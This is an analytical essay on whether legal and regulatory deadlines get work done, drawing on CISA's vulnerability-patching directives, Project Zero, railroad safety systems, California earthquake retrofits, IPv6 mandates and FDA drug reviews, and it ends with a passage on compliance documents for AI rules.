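Owners fixed 40% of the detected cases of listed flaws by CISA's deadlines. Some organisations always met the deadlines, while others never did. The rate also varied between flaws. Owners fixed more than 60% of cases of BlueKeep, a flaw in Windows, on time, but only about 9% of cases of one serious flaw in Microsoft's email servers.

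Some of the worst figures result from how Bitsight collected its data. Bitsight recorded no on-time fixes for another email-server flaw, known since 2020, but it began scanning for that flaw only in September 2023. By then most careful owners had presumably fixed it, so the scans found mainly machines that people had forgotten.

Edwards also found that federal agencies fixed 53.6% of the most severe flaws with a one-week deadline on time, compared with 34.2% for other organisations. Bitsight calculated that the agencies' rate was 56% higher for this group. Bitsight's summary gives 63%, which is the average across all deadlines and severity classes. Both percentages are relative, and the average absolute gap was about 15 percentage points. Even in the one-week group, agencies left nearly half of the most severe flaws open past the deadline.

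### Why owners might fix listed flaws faster anyway

The deadlines can't be the main cause of the gap between 174 days for listed flaws and 621 days for others. CISA's orders bound only a tiny fraction of the million organisations, so most of the owners who fixed listed flaws sooner did so without being ordered to.

Severity explains part of it. Nearly 60% of the listed flaws in Bitsight's sample were in the most severe class, compared with 30% of the others. Comparing flaws of similar severity makes the difference much smaller:

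| Severity | How much faster owners fixed listed flaws |
|---|---|
| Critical | 2.6 times |
| High | 1.8 times |
| Medium | Almost no difference |
| All severities together | About 3.5 times |

The remaining difference could come from the attacks themselves, since an administrator who reads that criminals are using a flaw has a good reason to fix it even without a government deadline. Owners fixed listed flaws about 2.5 times faster on average if criminals were known to use them in ransomware, in which attackers lock up a victim's files and demand payment. Some of the difference could also arise because CISA lists only flaws that owners can do something about, while some unlisted flaws may have had no fix for a long time.

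Within the catalogue, owners generally fixed flaws with shorter deadlines sooner. CISA set those deadlines partly by how dangerous each flaw was, so the danger, rather than the deadline, could explain the quicker repairs. Owners fixed flaws with six-month deadlines faster than this pattern would predict. Edwards thinks this is because the flaws were old. Patches had been available for years, so any routine update would have removed the flaws.

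The comparison between agencies and other organisations is better evidence, because both groups are working from the same list of flaws. But federal agencies tend to be large, and Bitsight found that larger organisations fix listed flaws faster, probably because they have better inventories and clearer plans. CISA also scans agencies' public systems and deals with their security staff regularly, and the experiments with warning emails suggested that getting the message to the right person may help a lot.

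Comparing federal agencies with private companies could understate the effect of deadlines, because some companies may be under similar pressure. Automox, which sells patching software, reports that auditors and insurers began asking private companies about the KEV catalogue within a couple of years. A company whose insurer expects it to fix listed flaws by CISA's dates effectively has a deadline too.

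State and local governments are a useful but rough comparison group because they share some of federal agencies' budget and hiring problems. Bitsight found that the government sector as a whole was among the slowest to fix listed flaws, even though it includes federal agencies. Edwards infers that state and local bodies were slower than federal agencies. The directive could explain this difference, but so could federal agencies having more money.

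A better test would compare agencies' lead on listed flaws with their lead on unlisted flaws of similar severity. The listing and its due date would explain most of a 15-point lead on listed flaws if agencies had no lead on unlisted ones, and none of it if they were 15 points ahead on those too. My guess is somewhere in between, but Bitsight's published comparison isn't enough to tell.

### Coverage fell while the rules stayed the same

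More recent figures are worse. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches found that coverage of listed flaws fell from 38% in 2024 to 26% in 2025. It also found that the median time for a full fix rose to 43 days, a figure cited by CISA officials quoted in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*.

CISA's BOD 22-01 was in force throughout both years, but its deadlines don't bind private companies. The fall therefore mainly shows what happens when most owners can treat the dates as advice, rather than a failure of the deadlines. It is also weak evidence about whether federal agencies needed the stricter rules the officials were arguing for.

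Verizon's 43 days and Bitsight's 174 days measure different things. Verizon's figure almost certainly covers only completed repairs, because if organisations fixed only 26% of the flaws, the median for all of them can't be 43 days. The same applies to Qualys's nine-day median, which held steady. A figure like Bitsight's, though older, is a better guide to how long a typical listed flaw remains open.

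Coverage has most likely fallen because security teams have run out of capacity. Qualys's steady median repair time suggests that they still promptly fix the flaws they get to but leave a growing number of others. If staff had just become less diligent, the repairs they completed should have taken longer. Verizon's median has risen, however, so the teams in its data may have become slower as well as more overloaded.

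Suppose a team can fix 100 flaws a week and the number of new flaws rises from 100 to 150 a week. After ten weeks, the team has 500 unfixed flaws, whether the deadline is three days or three months. A shorter deadline changes which flaws the team fixes first. It increases the number fixed only if managers respond by hiring people, automating updates or dropping other work.

Poor visibility and unclear responsibility also limit capacity, according to the experts Edwards consulted, because the security team often finds the flaws while a separate IT team has to install the updates. A deadline might help at little cost, because it gives the security team something to point to when the IT team has other priorities.

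### The 2026 directive

On 10 June 2026 CISA replaced BOD 22-01, along with an older directive on internet-facing systems, with BOD 26-04. Under the old rules a flaw's due date depended mostly on its presence in the catalogue. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) instead bases the date on four questions:

1. Can outsiders reach the machine over a public network?
2. Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
3. Can an attacker automate every step needed to exploit it?
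4. Would the attacker gain total control of the machine, or only partial control?

CISA publishes the answers to the last three questions for every numbered flaw, but each agency has to answer the first for every machine it runs. According to Automox, a machine counts as exposed unless the agency can prove it isn't. The rule is sensible because an agency with a poor inventory would otherwise get more time than one with a good inventory.

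News reports and vendors gave different accounts of which flaws get three days. CyberScoop mentioned those that meet all four criteria, while Federal News Network put the threshold at three. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) included every listed flaw that gives an attacker total control. The full set of combinations appears in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide from a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University:

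| | Partial control, can't automate | Partial control, can automate | Total control, can't automate | Total control, can automate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed, exposed | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days and check | 3 days and check |
| Listed, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and check |
| Not listed, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Not listed, not exposed | Next upgrade | 60 days | Next upgrade | 60 days |

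Federal News Network was right that a flaw gets three days if it meets at least three of the criteria. For flaws that meet fewer, the deadline depends on which criteria they meet, not just how many. A listed flaw that meets no other criterion gets 14 days, while an unlisted flaw on an internal machine gets 60, even if attackers can automate the attack and take total control of the machine.

Deadlines are counted in calendar days, including weekends. The count starts when CISA lists the flaw or when the agency finds it on one of its machines, whichever comes first, according to ENKVA's security newsletter *CISA's BOD 26-04 rewrites the KEV patch clock* (2026). An agency that discovers a forgotten server ten days after CISA listed its flaw may already be a week late.

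However, if an agency doesn't look for an unlisted flaw, the time limit for fixing it doesn't start. CISA (2026) reduces this problem by requiring agencies to let CISA scan their public systems and to confirm a list of those systems every quarter. CISA has less independent information about machines inside agencies' networks and relies more on reports from the agencies' own tools.

"Check" in the table means that the agency must also look for signs that someone has already broken in, which CISA calls forensic triage. This applies to listed flaws that give an attacker total control, if the machine is exposed or the attack can be automated. The requirement addresses the problem in the FIRESTARTER case, where an intruder could remain after the update that removed the original flaw.

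The check makes the three-day deadline much harder to meet. CISA's guidance, which Inside Privacy summarises, recommends that agencies identify affected systems within two hours of the listing. Within 24 hours, they should collect evidence from the machines' memory and then patch them, in that order because switching a machine off destroys the evidence. Analysis should follow on the second day and a written report on the third. An agency could easily install the update on time but run only a superficial check, and the written report might not reveal this.

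CISA required agencies to start updating their policies immediately and their procedures within 60 days, and gave them 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to meet the new timelines.

### The argument about deferral

Sistany objects that the next-upgrade tier formalises putting off repairs. Only two of the sixteen combinations fall into this tier. But CyberScoop and Federal News Network report that when CISA analysed one large agency, those two combinations accounted for more than 60% of the flaws, while the three-day tier accounted for 1%.

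Suppose an agency with that mix has 1,000 flaws. It must fix 10 of them within three days and about 390 within 14 or 60 days, and it can leave the other 600. If it does exactly this, it meets every deadline, but its remediation coverage is only 40%. Someone who saw only the compliance figure could reasonably think the agency had fixed almost everything.

CISA argues that agencies were never going to fix all 1,000 flaws, so the rules should at least make them fix the 400 most urgent. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, told reporters he hoped the directive would free up time for the most urgent flaws without adding to the total work. This is a good argument if capacity is the main limit, and the evidence suggests that it often is. Treating every flaw as equally urgent would take staff away from the ones criminals are already exploiting.

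CISA's case is weaker for flaws inside the network. An intruder who gets past the outer defences might use one of the deferred flaws to take over an internal server. CISA replies that such intruders usually rely on stolen passwords and badly configured systems instead of software flaws, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”* (2026). It therefore recommends safer settings, divided networks, and login checks that require more than a password.

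That may be true of past attacks, but intruders could change their methods if agencies fixed those weaknesses and left the internal flaws alone. The directive partly addresses this by giving a deferred flaw a 14-day deadline as soon as CISA lists it. But CISA lists a flaw only after attackers have started using it, so the deadline does not help the first victims.

Agencies can also move some flaws down the table by disconnecting the machine from the internet. This mitigates the risk and is often a good idea. For an unlisted flaw that gives attackers total control but that they can't exploit automatically, disconnecting removes the 14-day deadline. Agencies must still fix the most dangerous listed flaws within three days, contrary to Automox's claim that disconnecting moves them to a slower tier.

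As a compromise, CISA could publish coverage for each tier and the number and age of deferred flaws. It should have most of the data, since it has promised to monitor compliance and assess progress, according to HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive Improving How Federal Agencies Prioritize the Reduction*. If scheduled upgrades removed most of the deferred flaws, Sistany's objection would be much weaker.

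### Can agencies manage three days?

Butera said CISA chose a three-day deadline over a 24-hour one because it thought agencies could meet it. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's KEV catalogue, was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could keep up such a pace, though he accepted that the threat called for it. Mondaq's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, a legal alert, called the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and pointed out that the three-day deadline assumes a fix already exists.

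Three-day deadlines soon became more common. Beardsley, writing for his current employer, runZero, counted 31 in the roughly four and a half years of catalogue listings before the directive came out. ENKVA found that four of the next five flaws CISA listed, between 11 and 16 June, also got three days. The fifth, which an attacker could exploit only after logging in, got two weeks.

These figures are consistent with the 1% from CISA's analysis. Listed flaws are a very small part of what an agency has to fix, so most of them could be urgent even if urgent flaws are rare overall. But the work arrives unevenly, because a single flaw in a common product can affect hundreds of machines at once, and staff can't spread those repairs over the year.

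The October 2026 order on two PHP flaws was an early example of such a rush. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* that CISA gave agencies three days while the number of successful attacks was still unclear. Such a deadline shows how urgent CISA considers a flaw, but not whether agencies met it. In the November firewall review, CISA found entries marked "patched" for firewalls that were running the wrong versions, which is a reason to wait for scans before judging the results.

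### AI and the length of the deadline

CISA says it shortened the deadlines because AI may reduce the time between a patch's release and the first attacks. A patch can reveal the flaw it fixes, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of the software. If AI tools make this comparison in hours instead of weeks, a two-week deadline gives attackers much more time to exploit the flaw before agencies fix it.

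Even before 2026, attackers often exploited flaws before a patch was available. Qualys, whose report draws on over a billion records of repairs to listed flaws, cites Google's finding that in 2024 attackers began exploiting flaws an average of one day before the patch came out. A deadline for installing patches can't prevent those first attacks, but it can protect machines that attackers haven't reached yet.

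How much protection a shorter deadline adds depends on when the attacks come. Suppose an unpatched machine faces a 0.5% chance of a break-in every day:

| Days until the repair | Chance of a break-in |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5% |
| 21 | 10% |
| 174 | 58% |

With a steady risk like this, cutting the wait from 174 days to 21 does far more good than cutting it from 21 to 3, so CISA would do better to get agencies to meet the old deadlines than to shorten the deadlines for those that already do. But if attackers try to break into most of the exposed machines in the first week, a repair on day 21 comes too late for many of them, and the three-day deadline is worth the disruption. In its argument about AI, CISA is in effect claiming that the risk now comes early.

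AI also helps people find more flaws, which leaves the same security staff with more repairs to make and less time for each. It could increase the share of urgent flaws too. One of CISA's four criteria is whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and better AI tools will presumably let them automate attacks that used to need a skilled person. The deadline for an unlisted flaw that gives total control of an exposed machine would then drop from 14 days to three, even if the software hadn't changed. The 1% at CISA's sample agency may therefore be too low an estimate for future years.

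Owners can also use AI and other automation. Automox argues that a team can't meet a three-day deadline if every update has to wait for a ticket, a maintenance window and someone's approval. The company sells automation, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the point is hard to dispute when the approvals alone take a week. Skipping approvals is risky, though, because some exist to stop a bad update from taking down a working service.

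According to Automox, CISA will reassess the timelines every year and shorten them if attackers' AI capabilities advance. This is unusual because the deadlines then depend partly on what AI can do. It would count as a capability threshold only if CISA specified which measured ability would trigger the change.

### Deadlines backed by publicity

An agency can't install a patch until the software's maker has written one. The best-known deadline for writing patches comes from Project Zero, a team that Google set up in 2014 to find flaws in widely used software, including its competitors' products. The team reported each flaw privately to the maker, which then had 90 days to release a fix. After that, the team would publish the details whether or not the fix was ready.

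Google has no legal power over other companies, but publishing a flaw embarrasses the software's maker and puts its customers at risk. The maker also gains little from falsely claiming a fix, since anyone can check whether it has released a patch and researchers can test whether the patch works. Google can publish without asking a court or a legislature, so a maker has less reason to count on a postponement.

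Schoen (2022), in *A walk through Project Zero metrics*, counted 376 flaws that the team had reported under this deadline between 2019 and 2021. Makers had fixed 93% of them. Fixes took 52 days on average in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. These figures are much better than those for the KEV catalogue, but it is easier to organise one maker writing a patch than thousands of owners installing it. Schoen had no comparison group of similar flaws without a deadline, so makers may have become faster for other reasons.

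In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) compared how quickly software makers released patches for public flaws and for flaws that were still secret. Disclosure made a maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, if a maker has a 2% chance of releasing a patch on any day, half of its patches will take longer than about 34 days. If the chance is 5%, half will take longer than about 14 days.

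People chose which flaws to make public, so part of this difference could come from their choices rather than from publicity. The researchers also found that makers responded faster to severe flaws, which may attract more publicity. Still, the result fits makers' incentives. A maker bears only part of the harm from a flaw in its product, and its customers bear the rest, so it has reason to take longer to fix the flaw than would be best for everyone. Publicity makes the maker bear more of the harm caused by delay.

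Publishing a flaw before a fix exists can help attackers, and even after a prompt fix, customers who haven't installed it remain exposed. To reduce these risks, Project Zero began in 2021 to withhold technical details for 30 days after a fix if the maker had met the deadline. The delay gives careful owners time to update but does little for slow ones, since half of the listed flaws in Bitsight's scans were still open after 174 days.

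## Deadlines set by law for trains, buildings, networks and drug reviews

An administrator can often install an existing patch in an afternoon, but legislators also set deadlines for engineering work that takes years, and they have to guess how many. US railroads finished installing an automatic braking system in December 2020, five years after the original legal deadline. Californian cities that ordered owners to strengthen dangerous brick buildings had dealt with 87% of them by 2006, compared with 13% in cities that only wrote to the owners. Legal deadlines seem able to get slow work done, even after a postponement, but mainly when they apply to the work itself and missing them has consequences.

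### Positive train control

Positive train control (PTC) slows or stops a train when the driver makes a dangerous mistake. A computer in the locomotive receives signals and speed limits by radio and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't respond in time. METRO Magazine's *FRA Announces Full Implementation of PTC on U.S. Railroads* (2020) lists the four kinds of accident PTC is meant to prevent: collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, trains entering track where people are working, and trains running through a switch left in the wrong position.

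Railroads share track, which makes the work much harder. A commuter train may spend half its journey on a freight company's line, where its equipment has to work with the freight company's. GAO calls the track's owner the "host", the visiting railroad the "tenant", and the ability of their systems to work together "interoperability". A host could equip all its own locomotives and still not be finished, because one tenant wasn't ready.

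The Rail Safety Improvement Act of 2008 required the railroads to install PTC by the end of 2015. In October 2015, Congress passed a second act that moved the deadline to 31 December 2018. A railroad could apply for up to two more years, but only if by the end of 2018 it had installed all its PTC equipment, acquired the radio spectrum to run it and met certain other conditions.

The new date had little effect at first. Insurance Journal's *Many Railroads Slow to Adopt Safety Technology Even After Deadline Extension* described a government report that found many railroads had made little progress. In March 2018 GAO warned that many commuter railroads might neither finish that year nor qualify for more time (Sneider, 2018, *Many commuter railroads could miss 2018 PTC deadline*). Route Fifty's *Decade-Old Rail Safety Measure Will Take Longer to Implement* (2018) gives GAO's forecast from that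 September, and the chairman of a U.S. Senate (2018) committee gave the regulator's assessment shortly afterwards. The table also uses GAO's review of progress to the end of 2019 and figures that the Federal Railroad Administration (2020), which regulates railroad safety, published during the final year.

| Date | Progress |
|---|---|
| October 2015 | Congress postpones the original deadline |
| March 2018 | As many as two-thirds of 29 commuter railroads might neither finish in 2018 nor qualify for an extension |
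| September 2018 | 8 of 40 railroads expect to finish in 2018; nine commuter railroads are at risk of not qualifying |
| End of 2018 | Four railroads have finished |
| End of 2019 | The same four have finished; 7 of the 31 railroads that need interoperability have achieved it |
| 30 September 2020 | PTC is running on 99.6% of the required route miles, with about 223 miles left |
| 29 December 2020 | PTC is running on all 57,536 required miles |

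Progressive Railroading's *GAO* (2020) reports that almost all the railroads that missed the 2018 deadline received the full two-year extension. They finished two days before the extended deadline.

In December 2017, after Congress had postponed the PTC deadline, a passenger train took a curve too fast at DuPont, Washington, and derailed. The accident was later cited at a U.S. Senate hearing as one that PTC can prevent. The original deadline had passed two years earlier, so the accident might not have happened if Congress had kept that deadline and the railroad had met it. But keeping the deadline would not, on its own, have put the equipment in place.

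### The date or the conditions?

For most railroads, the end of 2018 was in effect the deadline to qualify for an extension. In March, up to 19 commuter railroads seemed likely neither to finish on time nor to meet the conditions for an extension. By September nine were at risk, and eventually nearly all the railroads qualified. Only four railroads finished PTC that year, so the others mostly did the work that the conditions required, which suggests that the conditions mattered a great deal.

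The evidence isn't conclusive. GAO's two-thirds figure was an upper limit, so some of those 19 railroads may never have been in much danger. Any railroad planning to finish in 2020 would also have needed to install its equipment by about 2018, even if Congress hadn't required it.

There are still good reasons to think conditions work better than a simple postponement. As in the earlier calculation of when a firm should bet on a postponement, a date becomes hard to enforce once most firms expect each other to be late. With conditions, the regulator can let most firms continue and act only against the few that fail. The conditions also made railroads pay for the equipment first. A railroad that has already bought and installed everything saves much less from another postponement than one that has bought nothing, so it has less reason to hope for one.

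In 2018 GAO said it was unclear what the regulator would do to railroads that failed to comply, for example by not applying for an extension in time. A railroad might have expected a fine, an order to stop running trains or nothing at all. This uncertainty could have weakened the conditions, but a commuter railroad with a small budget may have complied rather than risk a penalty.

The final deadline probably prompted the last railroads to finish. No additional railroad reached full implementation in 2019, and about 37 did in 2020. Procrastination could explain this pattern, but so could interoperability. Suppose four of a host's five tenants are ready in early 2019 and the fifth in November 2020. The host cannot finish before then, however early it does its own work. Many hosts waiting for a few slow tenants would all finish late and at about the same time.

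GAO also found that long-standing software and supplier problems had worsened by the end of 2019, as many railroads faced compressed schedules. A single national deadline may have added to these problems, because dozens of railroads needed help from the same specialists in the same months. Congress could have staggered the deadlines, though a host railroad would still have had to wait for tenants with later dates.

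Checks on whether the work had really been done were better than in the early Y2K programme. When the Federal Railroad Administration announced that the railroads had finished, it had certified that every host's system met the technical requirements. It relied on the railroads for the quarterly progress figures and for the claim that their systems were interoperable. The September 2020 figures also included railroads that were still running PTC as an advanced field test. By December, AASHTO Journal's *PTC Technology in Place on Mandated Rail Lines* reported that all 41 railroads then covered by the law had achieved interoperability. That would be difficult to fake for long, because trains cross from one company's track to another's every day.

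It is harder to estimate how many railroads would have installed PTC without the law, because every railroad in the figures was under the same order. The best available clue would be how much track outside the 57,536 required miles has PTC, since railroads installed it there by choice. A railroad gains less from installing PTC while its neighbours' trains still lack it, so it has a reason to wait for the others. A common legal deadline may have helped partly because each railroad knew the others would have to install it too.

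### Brick buildings in California

Many of California's older buildings have brick or stone walls without steel reinforcement. In an earthquake, a parapet can fall into the street, or a wall can come away from the roof so that the floors collapse. A 1986 state law gave 365 local governments in the most dangerous earthquake zone until 1990 to list these buildings and set up programmes to reduce the danger. It also required them to report their progress. The state recommended that they require owners to strengthen the buildings, but it let each government decide whether to do so and whether to set a deadline for the work.

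Sixteen years later, local governments had put 98% of the 25,945 buildings into programmes, but owners had strengthened or demolished only 70%, according to the California Seismic Safety Commission's *Status of the Unreinforced Masonry Building Law* (2006). That left 7,801 buildings at significant risk of collapse, so cities' compliance with the law made the problem look closer to solved than it was.

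The commission grouped the cities and counties by the kind of programme they chose:

- In a mandatory programme, owners had to strengthen the building or otherwise reduce the risk within a set time, which usually depended on how many people used it.
- In a voluntary programme, owners had to have the building evaluated and write a public letter stating when they intended to strengthen it.
- In a notification-only programme, officials wrote to owners to tell them that their type of building had performed badly in earthquakes.
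- Other programmes were variations on these.

| Programme | Buildings | Strengthened | Demolished | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 19,043 | 70% | 17% | 13% |
| Voluntary | 1,269 | 16% | 8% | 76% |
| Notification only | 1,487 | 7% | 6% | 87% |
| Other | 3,737 | 15% | 11% | 74% |
| No programme | 409 | 4% | 27% | 69% |

In the voluntary programmes, owners chose their own dates and announced them publicly. People who chose their own deadlines in the proofreading experiments usually set early ones. Many of the Californian owners may also have chosen early dates, but only 16% of the buildings had been strengthened by 2006. The commission thought the financial incentives were usually too small to persuade owners to pay. In the eight voluntary cities that offered incentives, owners strengthened 20% of buildings on average, compared with 14% in the 31 that didn't.

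Telling owners about the danger seems to have done very little. Owners in notification-only cities had strengthened a slightly larger share of their buildings than owners in places with no programme, who had strengthened only 15 of 409. The warning emails to website owners had a similarly small effect. When demolitions are included, the notification-only cities had dealt with 13% of their buildings, compared with 31% in places with no programme. But nearly all of that 31% was demolition, and owners demolish old buildings for many reasons unrelated to earthquakes.

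#### How the cities differed

Cities chose their own programmes, so the gap between 70% and 16% isn't all due to the mandate. Cities with mandatory programmes had 142 of these buildings on average, while those with voluntary or notification-only programmes had about 33. A city with many dangerous buildings has more reason to employ engineers who understand them. The percentages are also shares of buildings rather than cities, so a few large cities with mandatory programmes could account for much of the 70%.

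Some cities also had more time. Los Angeles passed its mandatory ordinance in 1981, five years before the state law, and other cities used it as their model. Property prices differed too. An owner who can charge high rents can recover the cost of strengthening a building, but one with empty flats in a poor town may never do so. Politicians there probably know this and may be reluctant to pass a mandate.

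These differences would have to be very large to explain the whole gap. Even if owners in the mandatory cities would have strengthened twice the share of buildings that owners in the voluntary cities did, because they were richer or better advised, they would have reached only 32% without a mandate, less than half of what they achieved. The commission's conclusion that mandates were considerably more effective seems right, even if the true effect was a good deal smaller than 54 percentage points.

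Local governments supplied the figures, and only 47% of those surveyed in 2006 replied. Another 51 had already finished. The commission used older answers for the remaining 98, so it may have missed some later work. The figures are more trustworthy than a simple statement that a building is safe, because strengthening a building usually involves a permit and demolition is hard to fake.

Strengthening a building to the state's technical standards should significantly reduce the risk of death from a collapse, but it doesn't eliminate that risk. Owners in mandatory cities had strengthened 18% of buildings to different local standards, and some of the early work may meet only part of the newer code. A strict count would therefore treat the demolished buildings as remediated and many of the strengthened ones as only mitigated.

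The comparison also can't separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the order, because every mandatory programme had both. A city could have ordered owners to strengthen their buildings without setting a time limit, but such an order would be almost impossible to enforce, because the city could never show that an owner was late.

Another rule shows how little an order may achieve without enforcement. California required owners to post a warning sign at the entrance to these buildings, which is far cheaper than strengthening them. Until 2004 there was no penalty for not posting one, and cities reported signs on only 276 buildings, or about 1% of those on the list. After the state added penalties, the number rose to 758 by 2006, which was still only 3%.

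By then progress had slowed. Between 2004 and 2006 owners strengthened 340 more buildings and demolished 375. At that rate, the remaining 7,801 would take about 22 years. Some were in mandatory programmes whose deadlines hadn't passed, but two-thirds were in places that had never set owners a deadline. The commission recommended that the state make strengthening mandatory everywhere.

### Moving federal networks to IPv6

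An agency can also meet a deadline by showing that it could do something and then not doing it. Every device on the internet needs an address, and the older standard, IPv4, has only about 4.3 billion, while the newer one, IPv6, has vastly more. In 2005 the White House's budget office, OMB, told agencies that their network backbones, the main links between their sites, had to be using IPv6 by June 2008.

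Official guidance then made the requirement much easier to meet. An agency had to show that its backbone could carry IPv6 traffic, but did not have to leave IPv6 switched on. Engineers could send test traffic across the network, record that it had arrived, and go back to using IPv4. An agency that passed the test had probably replaced some old equipment, but its certificate was a poor measure of how much it used IPv6.

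In 2010 OMB set a new deadline that outsiders could check agencies against: public websites and email had to work over IPv6 by the end of September 2012. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's standards laboratory, tested the sites from outside. Most still couldn't be reached over IPv6 when the deadline passed, four years after agencies had shown that their backbones were ready.

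OMB changed the measure again in 2020, telling agencies to run a growing share of their networked equipment on IPv6 alone: 20% by the end of fiscal 2023, 50% a year later and 80% by the end of September 2025. This measure is better because an agency can't meet it with a one-day demonstration, and removing IPv4 means finding every old program that still depends on it. But the agency draws up the list of equipment, so its percentage can rise because the list gets shorter, as happened with the Defense Department's Y2K systems.

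The IPv6 case is a poor guide to how agencies treat dangerous faults, because a shortage of addresses is an inconvenience and an agency that stayed on IPv4 in 2008 suffered no obvious harm. But it does show that when a requirement changes from "using" a standard to being able to use it, agencies can meet the deadline with a demonstration instead of doing the work.

### Haste in drug reviews

Unlike railroads and building owners, who were often late, drug reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually met their deadlines, and the worry is that they hurried. Reviewing a drug is different from making a repair, but researchers have a rare chance to see when officials made each decision and follow what happened for years afterwards.

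Until 1992 the FDA had no time limit for reviewing new drugs, and patients and companies complained that it was too slow. Under a law passed that year, drug companies pay fees that the FDA uses to hire reviewers, and in return the agency agreed to a goal of deciding on 90% of applications by a deadline. The limit is six months for "priority" drugs, which offer a significant improvement over existing treatments. For other drugs it was 12 months at first and 10 months after 1997. If the FDA missed too many deadlines, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

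Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, studied 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug that it hadn't yet approved. After Congress set deadlines for reviews, approvals clustered just before the deadline. The most convincing evidence of the deadline's effect is that the cluster moved when the deadline changed from 12 months to 10. Measured against a common baseline, the approval rate in the tenth month was 0.4 under the 12-month deadline and 7.8 under the 10-month deadline. Changing the deadline doesn't make drugs ready for approval two months sooner, so the deadline almost certainly caused the shift.

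The effect on safety is much less certain. Carpenter and colleagues studied 337 drugs from after 1992, comparing those approved in the last two months before a deadline with those approved at any other time. They allowed for the disease, the number of existing drugs for it, the year, the company's experience and whether the drug had priority. Drugs approved just before the deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious safety label, and 6.92 times the odds of being taken off the market for safety reasons. They also had more safety alerts.

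When an outcome is common, an odds ratio can make a difference sound larger than it is. If 10% of other drugs later received a black-box warning, 3.27 times the odds would mean about 27%, which is 2.7 times the rate. If 2% of other drugs were withdrawn, 6.92 times the odds would mean about 12%. Withdrawals are rare, so a few drugs could change the second odds ratio a lot.

Hurried reviewers could cause harm even if they were right to approve the drug. Carpenter and colleagues studied meetings of the FDA's outside advisers and suggest that hurrying most affects the final stage of a review, when officials settle the wording of the label and plan how to warn doctors about risks. Testing suffers in the same way when an engineering team runs late.

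A less worrying explanation is that reviewers may approve clearly safe drugs quickly and take longer over doubtful ones, which would then pile up near the deadline even if nobody hurried. But the comparison group also included drugs approved after the deadline, many of which were presumably difficult too. If difficulty were the whole explanation, these late drugs should have had at least as many problems as those approved just before it. They might still have had fewer if the extra months gave companies time to send more data, which would be an argument for allowing more time.

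#### The dispute over the data

The FDA has challenged these results twice. Carpenter and two other colleagues first reported the link in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008. FDA staff, including the economist Clark Nardinelli, disputed the data in a letter to the journal. Carpenter's team published a revised analysis that July and said the link remained, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

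The second challenge was to the 2012 study. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argue that Carpenter and colleagues did not account for obvious differences between the drugs and used data with several clear errors. When Schick and colleagues corrected the data and accounted for those differences, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant.

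Both sides had earlier positions to defend, since two of the three critics had already signed the FDA's letter and Carpenter's group had already published the finding once. A result that disappears after some corrections to data on a few hundred drugs was probably never very precise, but a link that isn't statistically significant in so small a set could still be real. The safety findings therefore deserve much less confidence than the finding about timing, which doesn't depend on counting rare events.

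*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that regulators around the world approve unusually many drugs in December, at the ends of months and just before major national holidays. Drugs approved at these times were linked to more hospital admissions, life-threatening incidents and deaths, especially the drugs regulators had rushed the most. Official deadlines did not explain this pattern, according to *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects* in Becker's Hospital Review. Officials seem to have been trying to finish work before the holidays or reach an informal yearly target.

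The FDA has a good defence against this finding. A spokesperson said that the agency made almost 40% of its approvals in December before the 1992 law, and that it has spread them more evenly since. If so, the official deadlines may have replaced one large rush at the end of the year with many smaller ones, each tied to the date when a company applied. A regulator worried about haste might do better to stagger deadlines this way than to abolish them, because people without official deadlines may set unofficial ones.

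Reviewers could also meet the deadline without approving a drug, by sending the application back to the company and asking for more work. Carpenter and colleagues left out drugs that the FDA never approved, partly because the records were incomplete, so their study can't show how often reviewers did this to avoid a hasty approval. Engineers under a repair deadline sometimes have a similar option, such as marking a job as waiting for a supplier.

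Even if the extra safety problems were real, the deadlines could have done more good than harm, as Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Some of that 14-month drop came from the fees, which paid for more reviewers, rather than from the deadlines. For a patient with a fatal disease and no other treatment, getting a drug a year sooner could easily be worth a higher risk of a late warning. The same risk would be much harder to justify for a tenth blood pressure drug.

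## What compliance documents show about AI rules with dates

Most AI rules with dates have required organisations to produce documents, such as inventories, plans, audit reports and safety policies. Researchers who looked for these documents found that many organisations hadn't published them. Where the documents exist, outsiders can rarely tell whether anyone changed an AI system. The clearest exceptions are cases where an organisation stopped using a tool instead of fixing it. Evidence from factories suggests that compulsory planning can lead to real changes, although the effect may fade.

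### The first federal orders

Two executive orders and an act of Congress in 2019 and 2020 gave US government agencies 45 requirements on AI. In late 2022, Lawrence, Cui and Ho looked for public evidence that agencies had met each one, and they reported the results in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023). They could verify fewer than 40%. For 26 of the 45 they couldn't tell either way, so agencies may have met many more than the researchers could verify.

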